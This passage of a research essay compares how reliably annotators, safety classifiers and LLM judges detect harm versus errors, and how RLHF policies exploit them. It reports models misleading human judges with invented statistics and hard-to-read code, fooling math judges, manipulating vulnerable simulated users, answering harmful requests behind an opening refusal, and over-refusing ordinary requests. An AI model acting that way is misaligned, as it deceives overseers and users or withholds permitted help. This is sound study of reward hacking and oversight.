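Correcting for chance agreement matters more when one label is rare. If a model writes harmful answers 5% of the time, two judges who each flag a random 5% will agree on 90.5% of the answers by chance. Ji and colleagues also compared the verdicts of people, GPT-4 and their own automated filter on answers from four models. The three disagreed more about the two Alpaca models, which gave many unsafe answers, than about the other two, which gave fewer. Ji and colleagues inferred that the evaluators agree on what is safe and differ slightly on what is unsafe. That may be true, but chance agreement is also higher when nearly all the answers are safe.

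Some of the safe answers were also easy to label, because it takes little skill to see that a useless answer is harmless. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, also examined BeaverTails. It used a classifier on the conversations that annotators had marked harmless and found that 19% of them were unhelpful.

BeaverTails can't provide the matching figure for correctness, because its helpfulness ratings were not meant to measure truth. Annotators were instructed to disregard honesty except in special cases.

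### Annotators can agree and still be wrong

If two annotators are each right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 81.7% then implies that each annotator is right about 90% of the time. For the comparisons, the implied accuracy is about 75% on helpfulness and 73% on harmlessness. But annotators who share a misconception make the same mistakes, so they can agree far more often than they are right.

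Judges can misjudge harm because they have a fact wrong, and the BeaverTails instructions seem to contain an example. A user asks whether it is safe to eat 4,000 mg of salt, and the model says yes, as long as the user controls other sources. The instructions tell annotators to mark this answer unsafe because it gets basic science wrong. But 4,000 mg is four grams, and the World Health Organization advises adults to eat less than five grams of salt a day. Whoever wrote the example may have been thinking of sodium, for which the limit is about 2,000 mg. Annotators who followed the instructions would all have given this answer the same label, and that label would probably have been wrong.

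In other cases the instructions simply stipulate what counts as harm. An answer that describes the events of January 6, 2021 as a Ukrainian presidential election counts as safe, because the error doesn't involve safety, law or morality. An accurate unemployment statistic about a racial group counts as potentially unsafe if the model states it without caution. An annotator needs to know the rules to reach these verdicts, and someone with different rules could reasonably reach the opposite ones.

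Ji and colleagues report that in the project's first two weeks, before these rules existed, annotators gave a single overall verdict on harmlessness, and a large portion of the ranking data was unusable. Annotators and researchers disagreed especially about sensitive topics such as gun control, and about whether an answer had to be correct to count as harmless. Splitting the verdict into 14 narrower questions raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Agreement probably rose because the annotators had a more detailed definition to apply, not because they had become better at foreseeing harm.

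*CourtGuard* (2026) interprets the remaining disagreement as a sign that many cases are inherently borderline. Some surely are, but careless annotation would also lower agreement, and neither raw agreement nor kappa can distinguish between the two causes. *CourtGuard* also points out that datasets define "safe" differently. In BeaverTails, a dangerous question followed by a refusal counts as safe because the refusal removes the risk. Many content moderation datasets count the same exchange as harmful because of the question itself. Labels can therefore differ between datasets even if the annotators make no mistakes.

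In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a later dataset from the same group, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) did consider accuracy. They told annotators to put accuracy first when rating helpfulness and to look up facts where necessary, such as whether the Florida panther is an endangered species. Annotators could skip questions that required expert knowledge of coding, finance or physics. This fits the original argument, since checking facts took research and sometimes expertise that the annotators lacked. But the skipped questions presumably received no harm ratings either, so the dataset probably contains few of the technical questions on which an ordinary reader might miss a danger.

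The PKU-SafeRLHF researchers had found in earlier work that people's harm labels varied significantly even after extensive training, so they showed annotators a label suggested by GPT-4, with reasons, before the annotators decided. They then accepted batches in which more than 85% of a sample matched their own standard. Agreement in this dataset isn't comparable with agreement in BeaverTails, because people who have read the same suggestion will agree more often whether or not it is right.

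### Automated filters can miss harm that is politely worded

Ji and colleagues also tested automated judges directly by running five filters on PKU-SafeRLHF's labelled answers. Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores text for qualities such as toxicity, profanity and threats. OpenAI's moderation tool covers hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2 are language models that Meta trained to classify conversations. The researchers trained the fifth filter on their own data. The last column gives the factor by which each filter cuts the odds of harm, calculated from its miss and false-alarm rates.

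| Filter | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cut in the odds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation tool (2023) | 95% | 0.2% | 1.1 |
| Perspective | 89% | 5.3% | 1.1 |
| Llama Guard | 41% | 5.5% | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13% | 10.7% | 6.9 |
| The researchers' own filter | 6% | 7.7% | about 15 |

About 46% of the answers in the dataset are unsafe. Of the answers left after filtering, about 45% would be unsafe with either of the first two filters and about 5% with the researchers' own filter.

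The filters that look mainly for overt harm did worst. Much of the dataset consists of practical help with wrongdoing, written in an ordinary tone. In one answer, the model calmly advises a company on how to bribe an official through an intermediary. The text contains no insults or threats, and the harm would come from somebody following the advice. A person would recognize this immediately, without any expertise, but a judge that has learned to detect harmful language may not recognize harmful advice.

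Some of these misses reflect different definitions of harm. OpenAI's tool had no category for bribery or fraud, while PKU-SafeRLHF's 19 categories include economic crime and white-collar crime. The researchers' own filter had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same annotators whose verdicts served as the gold standard. Its 6% miss rate therefore measures how well it predicts those annotators. The tools are also old, and newer ones may do better, though the commercial safety judge that Lee and colleagues tested in 2026 still missed 11% of harmful responses on different material.

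Even the best of the five was much worse at judging how serious a harm was. Ji and colleagues divided unsafe answers into minor, moderate and severe, defining severe harm as lasting damage to whole groups of people that requires a national or international response. Their filter classified 85% of moderate cases correctly, but only 64% of severe ones and 47% of minor ones. Its training data included far more moderate cases, which probably explains part of the difference. Severity also depends on consequences, which the filter had to predict from the text alone. These errors could matter in training, since a reward that scores a severe harm as moderate penalizes the policy too little for it.

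These results show that automated judges can do badly on harm, but they don't show that the judges would do better on correctness. Ji and colleagues didn't have a judge check the same answers for correctness, and RewardBench 2 uses different prompts for harm and error. Leike's planted-flaw experiment would be a fairer comparison. RewardBench 2 comes close to it for factual errors but has no equivalent for its safety prompts.

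### A high score doesn't guarantee a good training signal

Malik and colleagues also checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice. They used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a fixed model, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers started with a version of Tulu that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks and trained it separately against 17 reward models. Nine reward models from the same family as the policy, trained on similar prompts, had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, but all produced policies that averaged about 60 on the tasks. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores, from 69.4 to 72.9, but their policies averaged only 54.5 to 56.4.

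The average over nine tasks doesn't separate harm from correctness, so it can't show which kind of judgment suffered more.

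## What happens when a model is trained against the judge?

Training a model against a judge of correctness can make the judge worse at catching errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* showed this with human judges and models that were small for 2024. The judges rated answers from the same model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them, and the researchers counted how often the judges approved wrong answers.

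One task was reading comprehension. The model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it, and a judge had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. The other task was programming, where judges had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The reward during training imitated human judgment. For reading, the researchers tried one reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments and another fitted to users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, code earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

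| Task and reward | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training | Rise in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

The increases in misses given in the study's abstract, 24% for reading and 18% for programming, are in percentage points. In relative terms, misses rose by about 59% in reading with the verdict-based reward and by about 62% in programming.

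A change in base rates can't explain these figures, because the researchers calculated them only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The model's accuracy barely changed. With the verdict-based reward, judges ended up misjudging 58.5% of all the reading answers, which is worse than random guessing.

The trained model argued more skilfully for its wrong answers. It invented statistics that judges found authoritative, and it defended one option throughout, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from one option to the other. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote, while the earlier version's typically failed the first. The judges were probably not being careless, since they spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs.

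When the researchers used true correctness as the reward instead, the model became more accurate, and it misled judges far less often when it was wrong. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem. The time limits probably made it worse, since few people can read a passage of about 5,000 tokens and check an argument against it in three minutes.

### Automated judges of mathematics

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern with automated judges and grade-school mathematics. Wang trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Each judge was an ordinary language model that was given the problem and the proposed solution but not the known answer. Wang asked it whether the final answer was correct and based the reward on the probability it assigned to "Yes".

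Wang tested 12 pairings of policy and judge. The policy's average accuracy on unseen problems did not rise by more than four points in any of them, but the judge accepted more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded how many it accepted. The table shows some of the pairings, along with two control runs in which the reward came from the known answers.

| Policy | Source of the reward | Accuracy, start to step 150 | Answers accepted, start to step 150 |
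|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B judge | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B judge | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% |
| 0.5B | Qwen 7B judge | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% |
| 0.5B | Known answers | 33% to 32% | – |
| 1.5B | Qwen 3B judge | 61% to 59% | 69% to 90% |
| 1.5B | Qwen 7B judge | 61% to 61% | 66% to 78% |
| 1.5B | Known answers | 61% to 65% | – |

With the 0.5B policy and the 3B judge, the share of answers that were wrong but accepted must have risen during training. At the start it was at most 57%, even if the judge rejected every right answer. By step 150 the judge accepted 91% of answers, but only 25% of all answers were right, so the share was at least 66%.

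These tricks were simple. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Checking the addition would have exposed the error, but the judge had to answer in a single word, without working through the sum. A judge that could reason first would probably have done better.

The control runs, which took the reward from known answers, tested whether the training method could improve the policies. On a larger set of 500 problems, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges were probably the reason it failed to improve under them. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance, so its failure to improve under the 3B judge may have had little to do with the judge. Its fall from 33% to 25% is harder to explain without the judge, because it had no such fall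 in the control run.

Within each of the three model families that Wang tested, the policy fooled the larger judge less. With the 0.5B policy, the 3B judge's miss rate rose from 27% to 86%, while the 7B judge's rose from 16% to 47%. Across families, though, size didn't reliably predict how easily a judge was fooled, since judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters varied widely.

### Missed harm can shrink and still become a larger share

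Lee and colleagues ran this kind of experiment for harm. They trained two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, mainly against Jev, a commercial judge that takes a prompt and a response and returns the probability that the response is harmful. In their fixed test, Jev had confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses.

On harmful prompts, the basic reward was one minus that probability. On borderline and ordinary prompts, it was one minus the probability that the response was a refusal, so a policy could not get the maximum reward by refusing everything. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the training set.

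Lee and colleagues were most interested in confident misses, which are harmful responses that Jev considers at least 93% likely to be harmless. A developer might send Jev's uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge for a second opinion, but that judge would never see the confident misses. To count them, the researchers had another safety model, Qwen3Guard, label all 76,800 responses from each run. Its labels had no effect on the reward. They then calculated two figures:

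share of missed harm = confident misses / harmful responses

amount of missed harm = confident misses / all responses to harmful prompts

The amount equals the share multiplied by the fraction of responses that are harmful, so it can fall while the share rises if that fraction drops fast enough. Lee and colleagues call this concentration. They call it escape when the amount rises by more than chance would explain.

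In the main Llama run, these were the figures for every 1,000 responses to harmful prompts:

| | First 50 steps | Steps 150–299 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 103 | 30 | −71% |
| Of these, not confidently passed | 88 | 25 | −72% |
| Of these, confidently passed | 15 | 5 | −64% |
| Share of missed harm | 14.3% | 18.1% | +3.8 points |

Training reduced both the harm the judge caught and the harm it missed, but missed harm fell more slowly. In one run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses. It also fell in the ten other runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and in seven of the 11 runs the drop was too large to be chance. Missed harm made up a larger share of the remaining harm in most of these runs.

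The share is a miss rate, like the ones used to compare judges on fixed tests. By this measure Jev usually got worse during training. This can happen even if the policy hasn't learned to fool it, because training removes the obvious cases and Jev misses a larger share of the harder ones that remain. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model should care more about the amount.

By the same test, Wang's 0.5B policy under the 3B judge is a case of escape, because the amount of accepted error grew.

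### A yes-or-no reward let more harm through

Lee and colleagues then changed only the form of the reward. Responses to harmful prompts earned 1 if Jev put the probability of harm below 50%, and 0 otherwise. In two runs with Llama, missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points, meeting the criterion for escape both times.

In one of these runs, harmful responses fell from 195 to 124 per 1,000, but the number that Jev confidently passed rose from 20 to 37. A developer who looked only at the total would have seen an improvement, as would one who used HarmBench, a standard benchmark that measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. Llama's rate on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to about 16% in both runs.

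An invented example suggests why the form of the reward could matter so much:

| Response to a harmful prompt | Judge's probability of harm | Probability reward | Yes-or-no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.1% | 0.999 | 1 |
| Harm that the judge misses | 5% | 0.95 | 1 |
| Harm that the judge catches | 90% | 0.10 | 0 |

The training algorithm samples eight responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It also rescales the differences within each group, so even a small gap, such as 0.999 for a refusal and 0.95 for harm the judge misses, can favour the refusal. A yes-or-no reward gives both the same score, so training removes the harm the judge catches, but the policy can replace it with either refusals or harm the judge misses.

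This is probably only part of the explanation, because yes-or-no rewards also made learning more erratic. In 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, all eight responses earned the same reward and the policy learned nothing, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. When yes-or-no rewards did differ within a group, they gave the policy an unusually large signal.

Lee and colleagues also tried yes-or-no verdicts from a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The amount of missed harm rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but all four changes were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers didn't test Jev's yes-or-no reward on Qwen, so the escape might be specific to Llama.

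A graded reward doesn't protect against accepted errors when the policy can't solve the problem. All eight of its attempts may be wrong, and a finer scale then only helps it find the most plausible one. Wang's reward was also based on a probability, and it still led the judge to accept more errors.

The rise in missed harm was statistically significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 points in one run and 6.7 in the other. On the remaining prompts it was 1.1 and 1.2 points. Judges might have more trouble with health prompts because recognizing harmful health advice often takes medical knowledge. But only about a tenth of the harmful prompts concerned health, so they account for only about a third of the overall rise. Lee and colleagues chose this split after seeing the results, and the change on health prompts was not significant when measured with their second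 reference judge.

### Two reference judges can disagree about whether harm escaped

Qwen3Guard could share Jev's weaknesses and therefore undercount the misses. Safety judges tend to fail on the same responses. In the fixed test, two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, confidently missed 15 and 16, respectively, of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently missed. If Llama Guard 3's mistakes had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed about three of them.

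In their RLHF study, Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half and fitted a preference model to each half, then trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. The two scores were close at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the model used for training gave the higher score. Comparing the scores is an easy way to detect that a policy is exploiting its judge, but it misses mistakes that both models make. The data also mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, so the result doesn't show which was easier to exploit.

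Lee and colleagues used a second reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, a general model rather than a dedicated safety classifier. Its judgments mostly confirmed the results for Jev. Missed harm, as measured by this second judge, fell in 10 of the 11 runs with the probability reward and rose in both runs with the yes-or-no reward.

When WildGuard replaced Jev as the source of the reward, the two reference judges gave different results. Measured with Qwen3Guard, missed harm stayed at roughly 0.2% of responses in both runs. Measured with gpt-oss, it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other, though only the first rise was statistically significant.

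Most of the responses behind this rise open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. It seems to have relied too heavily on the opening words, and WildGuard presumably did too. The trained policies also scored worse than the original model in both runs on StrongREJECT, a separate benchmark that scores responses to harmful requests, which supports gpt-oss's judgments. No human checked these responses, but the results are some evidence that harmful responses can go undetected under a probability reward if the judge has an easily exploited weakness.

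### People found less missed harm, but rarely agreed on it

Human annotation made Jev look more reliable. Two annotators read 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs with the probability reward. Sixty were suspected misses, meaning that Jev had confidently passed them but Qwen3Guard had labelled them unsafe or controversial. The final human verdict was "harmful" for only 13.3% of the 60. Lee and colleagues estimate that their reference judges overstate confident misses by a factor of seven to nine.

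Confident misses made up about 1% of responses to harmful prompts in the later stages of these runs, by the stricter count that includes only responses Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe. In the audit, people called about 11% of such responses harmful. If the same rate applies here, the true figure is close to one in a thousand, but this estimate is very rough because the 11% comes from just 18 responses. Annotators also found harm in about 0.1% of the responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard called safe.

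However, the annotators often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.21 over the whole audit, compared with roughly 0.63 for safety labels in BeaverTails, and it was lowest on the suspected misses. When they disagreed, one designated annotator's label was used. If a "harmful" label from either annotator had been enough, 33.3% of the suspected misses would have counted as harmful, two and a half times as many as under the rule used.

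Altogether, the final verdict was "harmful" for ten responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini flagged none of them. Two of the strongest current models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each flagged only one, the same one. This could mean that even very capable judges miss the same kinds of harmful responses as Jev. But at most one of the two annotators considered each response harmful, so the models may have been right about some of them, and ten cases are too few to settle the matter.

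The models did better on responses where Jev had low confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected eight of the nine that the annotators considered harmful, but also about a quarter of the harmless ones. GPT-4o mini rejected seven of the nine and 58% of the harmless ones. A second judge therefore helps most when the first has low confidence. Lee and colleagues could have sent more responses to the second judge by requiring Jev to be 99% confident. In the fixed test, this threshold cut the share of harmful responses that Jev confidently accepted from 11.2% to 1.9%, but it sent 63% of all responses to the second judge.

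The audit covered only the last 50 steps of runs with Jev's probability reward, so it can't show whether missed harm rose or fell during training. Nobody has checked the apparent escapes by hand.

### A policy can refuse, but it can't decline to be correct

A judge of harm has an advantage in training that doesn't depend on how well it spots harm, because a policy can refuse a dangerous request, and a plain refusal is rarely harmful. If the judge gives refusals the highest scores, a policy that learns to maximize its score will refuse such requests, which is actually harmless.

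A policy can avoid harm by answering "I can't help with that", but that answer is wrong when the question is the sum of 5, 8 and 28. If the policy can't find the sum, it can increase its reward only by writing wrong answers that look right. Training could therefore produce less undetected harm than undetected error even if the judges of harm and correctness were equally perceptive. Some of the apparent support for the training claim may just reflect the policy's option to refuse.

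Refusal seems to explain much of the success of Lee and colleagues' runs. Late in the two runs they audited, 94.5% of the responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard classified as safe were refusals.

Bai and colleagues noticed in 2022 how easily a policy learns this. Their policy's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range in the human comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary range. This over-optimization happened partly because crowdworkers had picked out the more harmful replies. The model could learn from the data what to avoid, but beyond the first turn of a conversation the data contained no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the model to explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger proportion of helpfulness prompts.

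One aim of *Constitutional AI* was to eliminate evasive answers, so Bai and colleagues trained a model to explain its objections instead. Crowdworkers preferred this model to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. But a model that engages with a dangerous request gives the judge more to assess. The judge can approve "I can't answer that" at a glance, but it must check whether an explanation of why a certain mixture of chemicals is dangerous is itself dangerous.

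Some judges learn to prefer refusals and little else. When Tanwar and Atanasova trained small reward models on harmlessness data alone, the models chose correctly on 98.7% of the prompts that called for a refusal but only 5.8% of the prompts that called for an answer. Guessing at random between two responses would have been right half the time. The researchers didn't train a policy against these judges, but such a policy would presumably have learned to refuse nearly everything.

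In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a reward that strongly favoured refusal to train models that answer questions about images. The models were supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A much larger model then checked whether each response exploited the reward, for example by refusing a harmless question. It found exploitation in 42.6% of the smallest trained model's responses and 18.3% of the largest trained model's. Even for the largest trained model, it rated 54.9% of responses worse than those given before reinforcement learning.

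Exploitation rates fell to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest when the reward also compared responses with a reference answer. The rates were higher for questions that were ambiguous between safe and risky. The checking model's verdicts may be biased, since Yao and colleagues didn't compare them with human labels on a large scale.

Lee and colleagues tried to prevent over-refusal by penalizing refusals of borderline and ordinary prompts, with mixed results. Each cell in this table gives figures for two runs. "Borderline" refers to OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 prompts for measuring over-refusal. The last column shows how often another model preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's.

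| Policy and reward | Harmful requests that succeed | Borderline requests refused | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | – |
| Llama, Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama, with a helpfulness reward | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen, before training | 24.0% | 17.9% | – |
| Qwen, Jev's probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
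| Qwen, with a helpfulness reward | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

Qwen became much safer by refusing far more. In one run it refused three quarters of the borderline requests, up from fewer than a fifth. Under the basic reward, Llama refused fewer borderline requests than before, but its answers to ordinary questions became shorter and worse, because any reply to an ordinary question received the maximum reward if it wasn't a refusal. Adding a separate reward for helpfulness on ordinary and borderline prompts mostly fixed these problems for Llama and partly fixed them for Qwen, but both models could still over-refuse.

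These figures also vary widely between runs and within them. In one run that trained Llama on GPT-4o mini's verdicts, 73% of harmful requests succeeded at step 100 and 1.7% at step 200. If a developer tested only one of these checkpoints, their conclusion about the judge could depend on which one they chose.

Partial credit for "I don't know" would give a policy something like a refusal in mathematics. A policy that couldn't solve a problem could then earn some reward by saying so, which would weaken the incentive to make up an answer. The likely drawback, as with harm, is that the policy would give up on problems it could have solved.

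### Harm is more likely to survive when something rewards it

Lee and colleagues rewarded only harmlessness on harmful prompts, even in the runs that rewarded helpfulness on other prompts. The rewards therefore gave the policy no incentive to comply with a dangerous request, though it may have started with some tendency to do so. This makes their experiment a fairly easy test of the judge, because in practice harmful behavior often increases a policy's reward. For example, a product trained on user ratings may get higher ratings by flattering people or encouraging their bad habits.

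*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studied models trained to earn positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A random sample of 50 conversations would include, on average, one with a vulnerable user.

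The researchers then used language models as judges to filter out problematic outputs during training. This helped in some settings and backfired in others, and sometimes the manipulation became subtler. One would expect this result, because the judge removed the manipulation it recognized while users still rewarded whatever was left. Refusing wouldn't have helped the model, since users are unlikely to give good feedback to an assistant that won't answer.

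Manipulation is also harder to recognize than overt harm. Like a factual error, it works best unnoticed, so a policy can make it both more effective and harder to detect.

### The mathematics and safety experiments aren't a fair comparison

Taken at face value, Wang's results and those of Lee and colleagues support the training claim. Accepted errors multiplied under one judge of mathematics, while missed harm shrank in every run that used Jev's probability. But the experiments differ in almost every way that could affect the outcome:

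| | Wang's mathematics runs | Lee and colleagues' runs with Jev's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs early on | 39% or 67% wrong | 8% to 15% harmful |
| Policy | 0.5B or 1.5B, with brief training on worked solutions | 7B or 8B chat models that already refused many harmful requests |
| Judge | General models answering "Yes" or "No" | A commercial judge built to return probabilities |
| Gold labels | Known answers | Two other models, with a small human audit |
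| Easy way to earn a high score | None | Refusal |

Wang's judges had far more bad outputs to miss because of the difference in base rates alone. The gold labels also differ in quality. A program that compares numbers will rarely mislabel a sum, but in the safety runs the two reference judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.56 and 0.62, and the human annotators agreed even less.

The result also depends on whether one compares miss rates or the amount of harm missed. The miss rate of Wang's 3B judge rose from 27% to 86% with the smaller policy, while Jev's rose from 14% to 18% in the main run, so harm seems easier to verify by this measure. But in one of the runs with WildGuard, the miss rate rose from 3% to 55%, nearly as much as the 3B judge's. According to the same reference judge, the amount of missed harm in that run hardly changed, because harmful responses had fallen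 from 8.8% to 0.4% of all responses.

Yao and colleagues studied both safety questions and questions about charts, using the same family of models. They used different rewards for the two tasks, so comparing the results can't show whether harm or error is easier to judge. Their crudest safety reward favoured refusal, while their crudest chart reward depended only on the answer's format. In the chart task, the smallest model's reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, but its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value.

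A fairer experiment would use one policy and one set of questions, such as questions about medicines, where some false answers are harmless and some true ones are dangerous. The same model would judge harm in one condition and correctness in the other, using the same scale, and doctors would supply the gold labels. The researchers would need to start with similar rates of harm and error and run each condition twice, giving refusals full marks in one run and nothing in the other. If missed harm shrank only when refusals earned full marks, the advantage would come from the option to refuse, not from the judge being better at recognizing harm.

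## Can a judge tell whether dual-use content is harmful?

Doctors could probably label most answers about medicines as harmful or harmless, but some content has no fixed label. Dual-use content serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, an accurate guide to opening a common type of lock can help a locksmith or a locked-out tenant, but it can also help a burglar get into someone's flat.

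The judge can easily check whether the guide is correct by buying the lock, following the instructions and seeing if it opens. To find out whether the guide does harm, the judge would need information that isn't in the text: who is reading it, whether that person could already open the lock, and whether the manufacturer has put the same instructions on its website. The last two matter because, on the counterfactual definition of harm, the guide does no harm if a burglar could have opened the lock without it.

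A guide to getting into a locked house is more dangerous if it is correct, because a burglar can't get in with a wrong one. To know how dangerous the guide is, the judge has to check whether it works and also find out what the reader is likely to do with it. Judging the harm of dual-use content accurately is therefore at least as hard as judging its correctness.

The same is true of software security. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to do something its owner never allowed. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes ExploitGym, which tests in a controlled environment whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. People can also confirm that a reported flaw is real. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a European review of 27 software projects, in which maintainers confirmed 95% of the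 88 potential flaws they assessed, though OpenAI sells the kind of model that found them. The maintainers could reach their verdicts without considering who else might read the reports, which could help a defender fix a flaw or an attacker break in.

### Identical text gives the judge nothing to go on

Suppose 1,000 people ask for the lock guide, five of them are burglars, and the AI writes the same answer for all of them. If a judge reads only the answer and passes it, all five burglars get the guide. If the judge rejects it, 995 people with honest reasons go without. Passing a random 30% of the copies doesn't help either, because on average the judge would pass 30% of the harmful copies and 30% of the harmless ones. Whatever share the judge passes, an average of 0.5% of those copies will go to burglars, and knowing more about locks wouldn't change this.

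Real judges usually see the request too, and sometimes the earlier conversation. These can contain clues about the user's intent, but Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that safety systems can't rely on context that an adversary can easily make up. In one of the paper's examples, a basic question about how antibodies recognize viruses could come from a student or from someone planning an attack. The attacker only has to claim to be a student. Context can therefore help a judge catch people who state their bad intentions, but it helps little with people who lie plausibly.

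### Biosecurity experts changed their minds about two bird flu papers

Human experts faced this problem long before language models. By autumn 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had each written a paper about altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread among people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both manuscripts that autumn.

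The board considered the main finding important because nobody had known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread among mammals. But it worried that the details would help someone make such a virus, so it recommended publishing the papers without them.

The NSABB reversed this advice at a second meeting in March 2012. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarifications.

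The researchers had revised their manuscripts by then, and the board also had outside information. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012) lists the views of influenza experts, unpublished data about the spread of the virus, and security information. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported that Kawaoka thought the members had come to better understand the work's value for public health. Since the text and the outside information changed together, nobody can say how much each contributed to the reversal. But several of the majority's reasons concerned the world outside the papers. For example, the majority thought the findings could help health officials monitor the virus, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation against a pandemic.

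The majority thought the viruses described in Fouchier's paper did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters read the same version and thought the viruses did. They also thought the paper would help someone misuse the research in the near term, and doubted that health officials could use the findings soon. So the board disagreed partly about how to interpret the science, which is close to a question of correctness, and partly about what people would do with it.

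Two members chosen at random would have agreed about Fouchier's paper only 53% of the time. This was a single, unusually difficult case, so it doesn't show how often experts disagree about ordinary dual-use material. But the members had far better conditions than a judge that scores answers during training. They could question the authors, consult specialists, receive a classified briefing and deliberate for two days. There is also no gold label to show which side was right. Even if nobody ever misuses the paper, that could be because the risk was small or because of luck.

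### A laboratory trial left the size of the effect uncertain

Researchers can try to measure the effect of dual-use information instead of asking experts to predict it. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly chose 77 participants who could use both language models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The participants worked in a physical laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without their safety classifiers.

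Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference of one person is no evidence that the models helped or hindered.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone who took part. They were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also compatible with language models making success about a quarter less likely.

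Because so few people succeeded, the trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of doing so. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

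In a companion study, subject-matter experts and people with strong forecasting records also predicted the trial's results poorly. They expected success rates of 12% without language models and 27% with them. Both estimates were too high, and the trial found no increase from using the models. A judge of dual-use content has roughly the same task as these forecasters, since both must estimate how much the information will help someone.

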